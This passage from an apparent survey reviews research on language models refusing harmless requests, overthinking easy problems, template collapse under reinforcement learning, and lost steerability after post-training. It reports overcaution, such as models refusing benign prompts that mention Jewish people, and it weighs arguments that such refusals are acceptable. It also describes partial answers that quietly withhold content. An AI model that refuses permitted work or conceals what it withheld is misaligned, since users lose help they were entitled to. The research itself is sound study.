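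Progress between generations also depends on the test. From Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of OR-Bench's hard prompts fell from 87% to 31%. On ToxiGen, a collection of statements about social groups, Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusals of harmless prompts rose slightly, from 6.6% to 8.6%. A group's name could apparently trigger a refusal by itself. The rate for Llama 3.1 was 16.3% when the prompt mentioned Jewish people, and Llama 3 8B cited discrimination when it refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish.

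### Same task, different risk

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tests 19 models on requests from biology research, where harmless and risky requests share most of their vocabulary. Its 141 prompts come in sets of three that describe the same protein-design task and differ only in the target, which is an ordinary human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, or one from a toxin or a tightly controlled organism. The paper compares refusal rates at the lowest and highest levels of risk.

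Grok 4.20 had the largest difference, at 78.7 points, although it ranked only seventh in overall refusal rate. Kimi K2.6 refused about 95% of all prompts. Since each level makes up a third of the test, it must have refused at least 84% of the harmless prompts, which leaves a difference of at most 16 points. Several models refused fewer than 1% of prompts, so they hardly distinguished the levels either. For Claude Opus 4.7, the difference was 65% smaller than for earlier versions, and the model was no better at refusing the riskiest prompts. Refusals therefore flattened between versions of the same product, though Weidener and colleagues suspect that this reflects filters around Anthropic's models more than the models themselves.

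A model could show a large difference on this test without assessing the risk, because the prompts differ in the name of the target and the model could simply recognize the names of dangerous organisms. The riskiest prompts also describe legitimate research, and it isn't obvious that a model should refuse them. XSTest has the opposite design, with alarming words in harmless questions. A model would need to do well on both tests to show that it responds to the request itself.

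Good results on fixed prompts may not carry over to new ones. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), GPT-4o fell from third to ninth place in answering harmless requests when newly generated prompts replaced the fixed set. Claude 3.5 answered about 67% of the harmless requests in both sets.

### Which kind of training separates the two?

All of these tests compare finished models. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) instead trained each of three base models in three ways. The first was ordinary SFT on safe answers. The second was SFT on answers that began with reasoning, written by GPT-4o, about whether the request was harmful. The third was ORPO, which trains directly on preference pairs without a reward model or a reference model.

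The table shows how often each model refused the harmless questions in XSTest and how often it gave unsafe answers to StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests in several forms. The last column subtracts both figures from 100, as a rough measure of how well the model distinguishes harmless requests from harmful ones.

| Model and training | Harmless questions refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely | Separation, points |
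|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 6.0% | 65.5% | 28.5 |
| SFT | 59.6% | 34.3% | 6.1 |
| SFT with reasoning | 42.8% | 6.7% | 50.5 |
| ORPO | 34.4% | 1.2% | 64.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base | 0.4% | 72.1% | 27.5 |
| SFT | 36.0% | 31.0% | 33.0 |
| SFT with reasoning | 0.8% | 7.9% | 91.3 |
| ORPO | 31.6% | 0.0% | 68.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 17.2% | 33.3% | 49.5 |
| SFT | 62.4% | 7.4% | 30.2 |
| SFT with reasoning | 24.0% | 4.3% | 71.7 |
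| ORPO | 32.0% | 3.8% | 64.2 |

Ordinary SFT made refusals depend less on the request in two of the three models. In Llama, it cut unsafe answers by 31 points but raised refusals of harmless questions by 54. Qwen shows the same pattern, while Gemma's result is closer to an equal rise in refusals of harmful and harmless requests. ORPO, the preference method, did better than SFT on both kinds of request in every model, so in this experiment it made refusals more sensitive to the request than SFT did.

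The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method, because the data also differed. The SFT data combined 16,000 ordinary harmless prompts with 4,000 safety prompts, whereas ORPO used 11,179 prompts from a safety dataset. ORPO also started from the base model, so the results don't show what a preference stage adds when it follows SFT, as it usually does. Finally, the researchers detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, which base models don't use reliably.

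Nguyen and colleagues found that ordinary SFT affected refusal in Llama mainly through attention heads, which move information between the words of a prompt and which earlier work describes as sensitive to specific words. SFT with reasoning relied more on other components, called MLPs, as did ORPO in Llama. This suggests that ordinary SFT makes refusal depend on the wording of a request, while SFT with reasoning makes it depend more on the meaning.

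The internal evidence that refusals respond to surface features is weak. The most influential head in Llama after SFT made refusal less likely, so it can't be what triggers refusals at an alarming word. In Qwen, refusal depended mainly on MLPs under all three methods, yet SFT still produced the most unnecessary refusals. The XSTest results are better evidence. SFT had the highest rate of refusing harmless questions in all three models, and adding reasoning brought Gemma's rate almost back to zero. Reasoning and ORPO differ clearly only in Gemma, since their margins of error overlap in Llama and Qwen.

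### How harmful examples affect harmless questions

In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) propose that the way training examples influence one another can lead a model to refuse harmless questions, even when its training data answers them correctly.

Take a harmless question such as the one about the Python process, and let m be the log probability of a refusal minus that of the helpful answer. Suppose training takes a small step of size η on harmful examples alone. The change in m is approximately

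Δm ≈ η · ⟨g_refuse − g_help, g_harmful⟩

Each g is a gradient of the training loss, the direction in which changing the model's parameters changes the loss fastest. The first two are computed on the harmless Python question, one with a refusal as the response and the other with the correct answer, and g_harmful is computed on the harmful examples. The angle brackets denote how closely two directions agree. If learning to refuse harmful requests is more like learning to refuse the Python question than learning to answer it, m rises and the model becomes more likely to refuse it.

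Chen and colleagues found this imbalance in Llama 2 7B Chat. The gradients of harmful examples also pointed in very similar directions, so their effects accumulated, while the gradients of harmless examples pointed in many directions. One likely reason is that refusals use much the same words whatever the request, whereas helpful answers differ. If so, the uniform wording of refusals in the training data may contribute to indiscriminate refusal.

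The group also plotted the model's internal activity for harmful requests and harmless lookalikes. The two kinds formed visibly separate clusters at layer 13 but increasingly overlapped in later layers. Two-dimensional plots can hide differences, so the later layers may still contain information that distinguishes them. Even so, the model seems to have distinguished the requests midway through its processing and then made less use of the distinction.

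Their remedy takes the gradient of each harmless prompt that resembles a harmful one and removes the part that lies along the main refusal directions. It also adds a training objective that keeps the two kinds of prompt apart. This reduced unnecessary refusals by up to 14% more, in relative terms, than the next best method, without loss of safety. The experiment used SFT, so it shows one way refusal can spread between prompts but doesn't test whether preference fine-tuning has the same effect.

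### From refusing to safe completions

Until 2025, OpenAI trained its models to either help fully or refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the weakness of this approach with two requests to o3 for the same technical details about igniting a firework material. The model answered one in full and refused the other because its wording sounded more suspicious.

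Safe completion moves the judgement from the user's intent to the content of the answer. SFT first teaches the model three kinds of reply, which are a direct answer, general guidance without the dangerous details, and a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

r = h · s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. The safety score falls with the severity of a violation. Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as a good explanation of why the model can't assist or a safer alternative.

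Suppose someone asks a question about pathogens that either a student or an attacker might ask. A fully detailed answer might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal is safe but hardly helpful, and might get a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.6, the highest reward of the three. For the earlier question about how an anthrax vaccine protects people, the full answer is safe and receives a reward of 1. The best reply therefore depends on the request, and the model can do more than answer fully or refuse.

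To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise identical models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions, and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. Safe completions made answers to ambiguous requests safer and left safety about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests. Among safe answers, helpfulness on a four-point scale rose slightly for harmless and ambiguous requests and by more than a point for malicious ones.

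That last gain is mostly a change in the form of refusals. A bare refusal scores 1 on this scale, and a reply with safety information scores 2, so the gap in helpfulness between harmless and malicious requests narrowed. The safety scores didn't fall, so the narrower gap isn't a loss of sensitivity to danger, though it would look like one on helpfulness scores alone.

Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two models on 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the other model, and found its answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with safe completions, had a similar advantage over o3, but the two differ in many other ways. The paper doesn't report refusal rates on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so it gives stronger evidence of better replies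 to sensitive requests than of fewer mistaken refusals.

### One refusal for everyone, or a graded reply?

Stock refusals appeared early. In the XSTest experiments, nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals were some version of "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", while other models wrote longer and more varied ones. Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of the refusals from Anthropic's models fell under one reason, safety policy, and inferred that they came from a few templates. The method may explain part of this uniformity, because the researchers automatically assigned that reason to replies blocked by a content filter.

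Uniform refusals have advantages because people can learn what to expect and software can recognize a stock sentence and stop. With a partial answer, software might pass on the text with a crucial step missing. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users perceive five kinds of reply, describes an "illusion of compliance" created by partial answers. Because these answers give general information without any sign of refusal, the user may never learn that the model held something back.

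Another argument for a fixed rule is equal treatment. With its safety prompt, Mistral refused to justify discrimination against Romani and non-binary people but readily justified discrimination against disabled and trans people. A fixed rule would have protected all four groups. Röttger and colleagues also argue that some unnecessary refusals are worth tolerating if they make a model much safer, since a mistaken refusal is unhelpful but doesn't obviously cause harm.

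The case for graded replies is that requests differ in more than whether they should be refused. A shopkeeper who asks about common shoplifting methods needs an overview, and a flat refusal treats them like a thief. OpenAI's reviewers also preferred safe completions when they weighed helpfulness and safety together. Replies can be worded differently and still treat people equally, as long as requests with the same risk get the same degree of help. A graded policy can meet that condition if the degree of help depends on the request and not on the group it mentions.

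We can measure whether graded replies follow risk in practice. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a five-point scale of severity, from a direct answer, through partial help and a standard refusal, to a reply that scolds the user or ends the conversation. Comparing these scores with the risk of each request, before and after preference fine-tuning, would show how strongly the form of a refusal, as well as the decision to refuse, depends on risk. The nearest existing evidence, from RefusalBench, is not encouraging. Across the models it tested, partial or evasive replies made up 18% of responses to harmless prompts, where researchers' requests called for full answers, but only 13.5% at the highest level of risk, where outright refusals were more common.

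## Do models spend the same effort on easy and hard problems?

Many current models write out reasoning before they answer, and models working as agents also take steps such as searching files or running tests. Effort here means the number of reasoning tokens, steps or tool calls a model uses before it answers. Most of the research measures it in tokens. Naming the capital of France needs almost none, while a competition mathematics problem may need thousands.

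### Needless arithmetic

Before reasoning models existed, Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Over-Reasoning and Redundant Calculation of Large Language Models*, tested whether assistants calculate when they don't need to. They took school mathematics problems from GSM8K, removed the final question, and asked for a number that the problem already stated. In one problem, a large pizza has 16 slices, and the new question is how many slices a large pizza has. They counted any answer containing a mathematical operator as needless calculation. The last column shows the results when the prompt allowed the model to skip the steps if the question was simple enough.

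| Model | Answers with calculation | Accuracy without calculation | Accuracy with calculation | Answers with calculation, skipping allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 47% | 97% | 61% | 26% |
| Claude 2 | 75% | 99% | 85% | 41% |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 80% | 88% | 46% | 54% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 89% | 80% | 36% | 33% |

Llama 2 70B Chat answered the pizza question by adding up all the slices Albert had bought, and got 48. GPT-4 did a calculation in only 12% of its answers.

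Permission to skip steps considerably reduced needless calculation, so the models could detect to some extent that the questions were easy. But Chiang and Lee didn't give the same permission on problems that need calculation. The models might have skipped steps there too, which would make the reduction a uniform shift across easy and hard problems.

All seven models in the study had been through RLHF, and Chiang and Lee suspected that the reward models favored long answers with needless calculation. They couldn't access the reward models, so they asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to choose between a long answer of this kind and a short one. When the two answers were correct, both models preferred the long one. When the long answer was wrong, ChatGPT still preferred it, and GPT-4 chose it 34% of the time. These results make the explanation plausible, but the study didn't compare the models with versions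 from before RLHF. Another cause Chiang and Lee suggest is that instruction tuning teaches models to work step by step on anything that looks like mathematics.

### Harder problems get more reasoning

That study used only easy questions, so it can't show whether effort rises with difficulty. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tests models on both easy questions, such as converting one metre to centimetres, and hard ones, such as logic puzzles, mazes and competition mathematics.

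| Model | Tokens, simple questions | Tokens, hard problems | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magistral Small | 3,303 | 16,788 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 1,588 | 13,858 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, thinking | 706 | 14,035 | 20 |
| o3 | 235 | 6,273 | 27 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 154 | 4,968 | 32 |

None of these models spends the same effort on easy and hard problems, but most spend too much on the easy ones. Qwen3-8B got 98% of the easy problems right with reasoning and 96% without it. On the hard problems, its accuracy was 48% with reasoning and 14% without, so turning reasoning off leaves too little effort for them. Aggarwal and colleagues selected most of the hard tasks because reasoning helps on them, so the benchmark compares two extremes and provides little information about the problems in between.

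Other studies cover a wider range of difficulty. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several mental skills, reports that token use rose roughly exponentially with difficulty in essentially every model. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), models used about 4,000 to 11,000 tokens on trivial puzzles and 20,000 to 61,000 on puzzles that are hard for people. GPT-5's accuracy still fell from 83.8% on the trivial puzzles to 5.7% on the hard ones.

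Some evidence suggests that models spend too little effort on the hardest problems. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) sorts mathematics problems into four levels of difficulty. On failed attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 used 101,700 tokens at the easiest level and 73,900 at the hardest, while DeepSeek V4 Pro used 79,100 and 54,800. The paper interprets this as models giving up sooner on hard problems. But failures on easy problems are unusual and may come from unusually long attempts, which would exaggerate the drop. Over all attempts, DeepSeek V4 Pro's average fell only from 62,800 to 54,800, and two other models' averages rose slightly.

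Giving up early may also be sensible. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that reasoning length mattered mainly on questions a model sometimes gets right. Accuracy was high at almost any length on easy questions and low at any length on the hardest. The need for effort therefore rises with difficulty, then falls once a problem is out of the model's reach, so a straight line fitted to effort against difficulty could look flat even when the model adjusts its effort sensibly.

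### How much of the reasoning was necessary?

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (*How Much Thinking is Enough?*, 2026) measured the surplus directly by cutting reasoning short. They collected 1,880 correct answers to mathematics problems from four reasoning models and divided the reasoning into steps. They then made each model answer after its first step, after its second, and so on, until it gave the correct answer. They counted any later steps as redundant. The table shows results for two of the models on competition problems at three levels of difficulty.

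| Difficulty | DeepSeek-R1, steps needed | DeepSeek-R1, redundant | QwQ-32B, steps needed | QwQ-32B, redundant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1.6 | 72% | 1.1 | 95% |
| Level 3 | 5.1 | 75% | 6.0 | 92% |
| Level 5 | 19.0 | 59% | 16.0 | 85% |

The models reasoned for longer on problems that required it, but at every difficulty level they reasoned much more than they needed to. The excess made up a larger share of their reasoning on the easiest problems than on the hardest.

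These percentages probably overstate the waste. The first correct answer may be a lucky guess, and the model can't compare it with the correct answer, so some later steps are checks that a careful solver would also make. When a different model, GPT-4o mini, answered from the same partial reasoning, the redundant share fell from 61–93% to 31–60%. However, Zhai and colleagues didn't test the models with no reasoning at all, so a model that can answer an easy problem immediately will seem to need one step.

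### Human solving times as a measure of need

MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes a study by Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and others that compared how long people took to solve seven types of problem with how many tokens reasoning models used on the same types. Problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that the average correlation between time and tokens was 0.57 within a problem type and 0.97 across types.

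Longer questions take people more time to read, which could explain part of such a correlation. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) controlled for question length and still found a clear correlation for GPT-OSS-120B. Hu and Wang found something similar with sums that require carrying a digit, which are harder without being longer. GPT-OSS-120B used more tokens on these sums when they were written in numerals, and people were also slower.

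*Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of comparison to study training. DeepSeek-R1 learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and its effort had an average correlation of 0.64 with human times. The average was 0.34 for six smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained by SFT on its written reasoning. Ordinary instruction-tuned versions of the smaller models averaged 0.53, so distillation made effort follow human difficulty less closely.

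Hu and colleagues attribute this to the distilled models multiplying the length of their reasoning by about 2.44 on every problem. That can't explain it, because the correlations use logarithms, and multiplying every length by the same number leaves them unchanged. The factor comes from averages of tokens per correct answer, which can rise steadily while the lengths on individual problems become less orderly.

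The flattening of effort here comes from SFT. DeepSeek-V3, which Hu and colleagues describe as a standard RLHF model, still matched its effort to difficulty fairly well, with a correlation of 0.56. But without a version from before RLHF, we can't tell whether RLHF strengthened or weakened that correlation.

### Why training doesn't discourage extra reasoning

Reasoning models usually learn by RLVR, which rewards a correct answer whether the reasoning took ten steps or a thousand. Zhai and colleagues analyse this with a simple model. A problem needs K successful steps, each attempted step succeeds with probability p, and the model stops after T steps. Training maximizes

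J = P(at least K successes) − λ · E[T]

where λ is a charge for each step. They prove that without a charge (λ = 0), no finite average length is optimal, because another attempt can only help.

However, the proof implicitly assumes that the model can't tell when it has made K successful steps. A model with that ability could stop at that moment, after K/p steps on average, and would always be right. On this account, models overthink partly because they can't tell when they have finished.

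Even a fixed penalty per step makes such a model adjust its effort, because the correctness reward makes the benefit of another step depend on the problem. With p at one half and λ at 0.01, the best length is 6 steps for a problem that needs one success and 17 for a problem that needs five. A model that could stop as soon as it had enough successes would need 2 and 10 steps on average. The excess is proportionally larger on the easier problem, as in the experiments.

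Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, attribute longer reasoning to a detail of GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. GRPO divides the credit or blame for an answer equally among its tokens. If a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, each token loses 0.01 when the answer has 100 tokens but only 0.001 when it has 1,000. Long wrong answers are therefore discouraged less per token. This effect arises only when the model makes mistakes, which are more common on hard problems, so it might lengthen reasoning there even when the extra reasoning doesn't help. Longer reasoning on harder problems therefore isn't necessarily a sign that the model has judged their difficulty well.

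### Reasoning that would suit any problem

Reasoning can have a suitable length and still have little to do with the problem. For example, an agent solving a puzzle might write before each move that it should plan ahead and avoid getting stuck, in different words each time. Wang and colleagues study this pattern, the template collapse mentioned earlier, in *RAGEN-2*.

In most of their experiments, they trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for up to 400 rounds of reinforcement learning. The tasks included mathematics, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets) and FrozenLake (a game in which an agent crosses slippery ice).

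To detect template collapse, the researchers take the reasoning a model wrote for each prompt in a batch and compute the probability the model assigns to that text after every prompt in the batch. They then count how often the original prompt gives the highest probability. A remark that the box is left of the target fits some Sokoban positions much better than others, while advice to plan ahead fits them all. With 64 prompts, reasoning that doesn't depend on the prompt would match the original one only 1 time in 64, or 1.6%.

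A finer score compares the text's average log probability per token given its own prompt with its average given a mixture of all the prompts. It is near zero when the prompt makes no difference. Neither version measures the quality of the reasoning, since copying details from the prompt would raise both.

In ordinary training, the agents' outputs began to depend less on the input early on, while outputs for the same input became more varied. The agents' success rate fell only later, so the test gave an early warning that entropy did not. Reasoning also became shorter in all eight runs the researchers checked for this, including one that used their remedy for template collapse, so shorter reasoning is not a reliable sign of collapse.

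Across runs with different training settings, a version of the input-dependence score correlated moderately with final performance (rank correlation +0.39). Measures of entropy, which developers commonly monitor, were slightly misleading, with correlations between −0.11 and −0.14.

### When all attempts earn the same reward

Wang and colleagues attribute template collapse to weak differences in reward. Training compares the rewards of several attempts at each prompt x, and the size of the resulting task update can't exceed

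C · √Var(R | x)

where Var(R | x) is the variance of the rewards and C doesn't depend on them. If every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, the variance is zero and the prompt teaches the agent nothing about the task. Training still applies its regularization, here a KL penalty and a bonus for entropy, and these terms don't depend on the reward. When the researchers sorted prompts into six groups by variance, the task update grew with the variance while the regularization update stayed about the same size.

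They then trained four agents on Sokoban, each using only the prompts from one quarter of the variance range.

| Prompts used in training | Success rate | Dependence on input | Variety within an input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest variance | 21.1% | 0.95 | 2.02 |
| Second quarter | 19.5% | 0.93 | 1.53 |
| Third quarter | 10.7% | 0.81 | 1.41 |
| Lowest variance | 11.0% | 0.73 | 1.87 |

The bottom row shows template collapse most clearly, because variety is almost as high as in the top row but dependence on the input is lowest.

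The experiment supports the importance of reward variance more strongly than the role of regularization. A KL penalty pulls the model toward the reference model, whose reasoning may depend on the prompt, so a penalty of the same size on every prompt doesn't necessarily push the reasoning toward the same text. Changing the strength of the KL penalty or entropy bonus mostly changed how varied the reasoning was, and had little effect on how much it depended on the input.

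The remedy is to skip prompts with little variance. In each round, the researchers rank the prompts by variance and keep the highest until they account for a set share of the total, such as 90%. With a standard algorithm, this raised the 3-billion-parameter model's best success rate from 12.9% to 28.9% on Sokoban and from 67.0% to 77.9% on FrozenLake. It made almost no difference on two mathematical tasks where success was already above 90%. The average rose by 0.8 to 35.8 points for all eleven combinations of algorithm and model, although eight of the forty individual results fell by up to 3 points. Small changes may be noise, since the unfiltered Sokoban result was 12.9% in one experiment and 15.6% in another with the same batch sizes.

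Performance can improve even as input dependence falls. When the researchers kept every prompt but trained on only the best and worst attempts at each, Sokoban success rose from 12.9% to 16.8% while the input-dependence score fell from 0.83 to 0.20. Filtering prompts raised success to 23.6% and the score to 1.80. Filtering stopped helping on FrozenLake when moves were 80% to 100% random, because differences in reward then mostly reflected luck.

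*RAGEN-2* trains agents on task rewards, without preference data. It shows that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour vary less from input to input, but not that preference fine-tuning does. RLHF could have a similar problem if a reward model gave nearly equal scores to all the answers to a prompt, but the experiments don't test this.

### Teaching a model to adjust its effort

Training on preference pairs can also correct how much effort a model spends. In *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answered each question 16 times. Its answers averaged about 7,000 tokens, although the shorter ones, at about 2,200 tokens, were over 90% correct. Using questions the model always got right, the researchers trained it to prefer its shortest answer to its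 longest. They compared several methods, including their own, LCPO, on two test sets, the harder of which is MATH-500.

| Added training | GSM8K, tokens | MATH-500, tokens | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,677 | 4,223 | 2,546 | 2.5 |
| SFT | 805 | 3,844 | 3,039 | 4.8 |
| DPO | 1,059 | 2,823 | 1,764 | 2.7 |
| LCPO | 796 | 2,033 | 1,237 | 2.6 |

DPO shortened answers by about a third on both test sets, and LCPO by about half. Neither lowered accuracy by more than about a point. Because each method shortened answers by a similar proportion on both sets, the ratio between easy and hard answer lengths stayed about the same, though the difference in tokens shrank. Preference training on easy questions alone therefore reduced effort on hard ones too. SFT made effort depend more on difficulty, but lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 2.4 points. The preference pairs came from a rule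 about length, so these results don't show what training on people's preferences would do.

Another approach is to train a model to decide whether to reason at all. In *When2Think* (2026), the share of problems on which the model reasoned rose from about 20% at the easiest level of MATH-500 to over 70% at the hardest. At the hardest level, it was as accurate as a comparison model and used 2,276 fewer tokens. GR3, the method described earlier for final answers, also lets the appropriate length vary with the problem. But Aggarwal and colleagues found that several ways of reducing overthinking made results on hard problems worse.

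OpenAI had the same aim in 2025. It says it overhauled how it trained GPT-5.1 to think so that the model would spend fewer tokens on straightforward tasks. According to AIgazine's figures from the company's chart, GPT-5.1 used 57% fewer tokens than GPT-5 at the 10th percentile of difficulty, the same number at the median and 71% more at the 90th percentile. The ratio of hard-end to easy-end token use was therefore about four times as large as GPT-5's. This is the opposite of flattening, but the comparison is OpenAI's own and doesn't show whether the hard tasks needed the extra tokens.

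### Effort that the user sets

In current models, effort often depends on both the model's own judgement and a setting. According to Anthropic, adaptive thinking is always on in Claude Fable 5.2, and the model determines when and how much to think, while an effort setting controls how deeply. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* says that the setting also affects how many files the model reads, how much it verifies, and how far it continues before checking with the user.

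The effort setting can affect how well a model's effort follows difficulty. AWS's *Adaptive thinking*, a guide to using Claude through Amazon's cloud service, says that at the default high setting the model almost always thinks, but at lower settings it may skip thinking on simpler problems. A high setting can therefore remove the difference in whether the model thinks at all on easy and hard requests, though the amount of thinking may still vary.

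How much an effort setting changes the number of tokens a model uses depends on the model and task. *Exstill* (2026) reports that raising DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's effort from 25 to 100 increased its average answer length on a mathematics competition from 4,600 tokens to 11,400. But in Hu and Wang's experiments, GPT-OSS used almost the same number of tokens on simple arithmetic at low, medium and high effort, and the correlation between its token counts and human solving times hardly changed. Hu and Wang conclude that the setting acts more as an upper limit than as a way to adjust effort, and that training has already fixed how the model divides its effort between problems. *ReasonLab* (2026) found that models used only 7% to 20% of a medium reasoning budget on multiple-choice questions, so raising the limit could hardly affect them.

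Defaults matter because few people will change the effort setting for each question. *Exstill* lists several models that default to their highest effort level, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. Someone who asks one of them for the capital of France is therefore requesting maximum effort without knowing it, and the reasoning stays short only if the model adjusts its length to the question.

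## Can the prompt bring back behaviour that training made rare?

A narrow default does little harm if people can easily override it. For example, an assistant can suggest recipes with meat by default if it stops when someone says they are vegan. The problem is more serious if it keeps suggesting meat or can no longer tell which recipes are vegan.

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) distinguishes default collapse, where a model's ordinary answers concentrate on one perspective, from steerability loss, where instructions to take another perspective stop working. Only steerability loss is flattening, because the answer no longer depends on an instruction that should change it.

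### Training a model to take one side

The experiments used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two reasonable answers. The questions cover six dimensions of cultural values, including individualism versus collectivism. For each dimension, the researchers trained a separate copy of a model to favour each side, making twelve runs. They used SFT on Llama 3.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama 3.1. They held out 1,536 questions for testing, including all those about work and family.

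This training was deliberately one-sided and used only multiple-choice questions. Ordinary post-training combines many goals, so the results show how one-sided training can affect steerability, but they don't measure how much steerability a typical assistant has lost.

The researchers ran three tests. In the default test, the model chose an answer without instruction about perspective. In the steering test, the prompt gave a principle, such as putting personal autonomy first, and an instruction to follow it without exception. In the recognition test, the model only had to pick the answer that fitted the principle. A question counted as steerable or recognized only if the model succeeded for both sides, so a model that ignored the principle scored zero. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 before and after SFT.

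| Test questions | Default on the trained side | Steerable | Recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, before training | 50% | 88% | 76% |
| New questions on familiar topics, after training | 100% | 0.5% | 10% |
| Work, after training | 99% | 1% | 12% |
| Family, after training | 99% | 1% | 11% |

The first 50% is automatic, because the copies were trained toward opposite sides. The results on work and family show that the models had learned to favour a value in general, including on topics that were not in their training.

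The near-zero steerability may exaggerate the loss, because the test records only which answer is more likely. Suppose the odds of the trained answer over the alternative are 9 to 1 under one instruction and 1 to 9 under the opposite instruction. If training multiplies both odds by 20, they become 180 to 1 and about 2.2 to 1. Switching the instruction still changes the odds by a factor of 81, but the question counts as unsteerable because the trained answer is more likely both times.

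For a finer measure, a judge model rated Llama's free-form answers from 1 (fully on the opposing side) to 7 (fully on the trained side). The last column is the difference between the ratings under the two instructions.

| SFT updates | Multiple-choice questions steerable | Rating, no instruction | Rating, told to take the trained side | Rating, told to take the opposing side | Effect of the instruction |
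|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 4.00 | 6.28 | 1.72 | 4.56 |
| 48 | 27% | 5.54 | 6.53 | 2.06 | 4.47 |
| Final | 0.9% | 6.09 | 6.59 | 2.88 | 3.71 |

After 48 updates, most multiple-choice steerability had disappeared, but the instruction still affected free-form answers almost as much as before. By the end of training, its effect on free-form answers had fallen by about a fifth. In GPT-4.1 mini too, free-form steerability stayed high for most of SFT and declined only at the last two checkpoints. Free-form answers therefore did become less steerable, but later and much less than the multiple-choice results suggest.

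### Does stronger training cost more steerability?

In the DPO experiments, the default moved almost completely to the trained side at every strength of the KL penalty. Steerability and recognition stayed above 80% with the penalty (β) at 2, but both fell below 25% with it at 0.05. A model can therefore take the same side nearly every time by default and still switch when told to, if training keeps it close enough to the reference model.

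The results for RLHF were less consistent. On multiple-choice questions, steerability fell as training went on, and it fell faster with a weaker penalty. In free-form answers, the drop in steerability depended on the length of training, and the models with strong penalties ended up the least steerable. On a scale where 7 means fully following the instruction and 4 means ignoring it, the average score fell from 6.28 to 4.31 with a penalty of 0.1, but only to 5.38 with a penalty of 0.001.

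The strongly penalized models probably had another problem. With the penalty at 0.1, their defaults stayed on whichever side the original model favoured. They gave the two answer letters only 13% of the probability for the next token, and the judge rejected 31% of their free-form answers as malformed. Each setting was trained only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

The RLHF experiments also tested whether training amplifies majorities, as described earlier. When a quarter of the preference labels favoured the other side, the default reached 93% under the weakest penalty, about the same as with unanimous labels (92%). With 45% of labels on the other side, it reached 70%.

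### Can't follow or won't follow?

A model might fail to follow an instruction because it doesn't recognize which answer fits, or because it recognizes that answer but still gives its usual one. On most of the questions where steering failed, the model also failed to recognize the right answer. On a smaller group, it recognized the right answer but didn't give it.

To test the connection, Dierking and colleagues took the Llama models that had lost their steerability and trained them only on recognition questions, covering both sides. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, while the models' default answer stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions. Their free-form answers scored 6.63 for following instructions, slightly above the original model's 6.28. But one of the twelve models produced mostly malformed answers, and another lost much of its trained default.

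The extra training may have broken a habit of picking the trained option rather than restored a lost understanding of the opposing view. The recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, and the training made each side the right answer equally often. This explanation would fit the free-form results, where models argued for a view whose multiple-choice option they no longer picked.

The two abilities also changed differently in a smaller experiment, which used survey questions that political groups answer differently. After one-sided SFT, steerability fell from 46% to 31%, while recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Recognition training then raised both to about 65%.

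### Setting the mix of perspectives

Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to prevent default collapse during training. The developer chooses a target q, which gives the share of answers that should express each perspective. Training maximizes the usual objective minus a penalty for missing the target:

J(x) − λ · KL(p(· | x) ‖ q(· | x))

Here J(x) is the ordinary RLHF objective, p is the model's actual mix of perspectives, and λ is the price of departing from the target. The best mix is a compromise between the target and the mix that ordinary RLHF would produce:

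p*(s) ∝ p_RLHF(s)^(1 − a) · q(s)^a, where a = λ / (λ + β)

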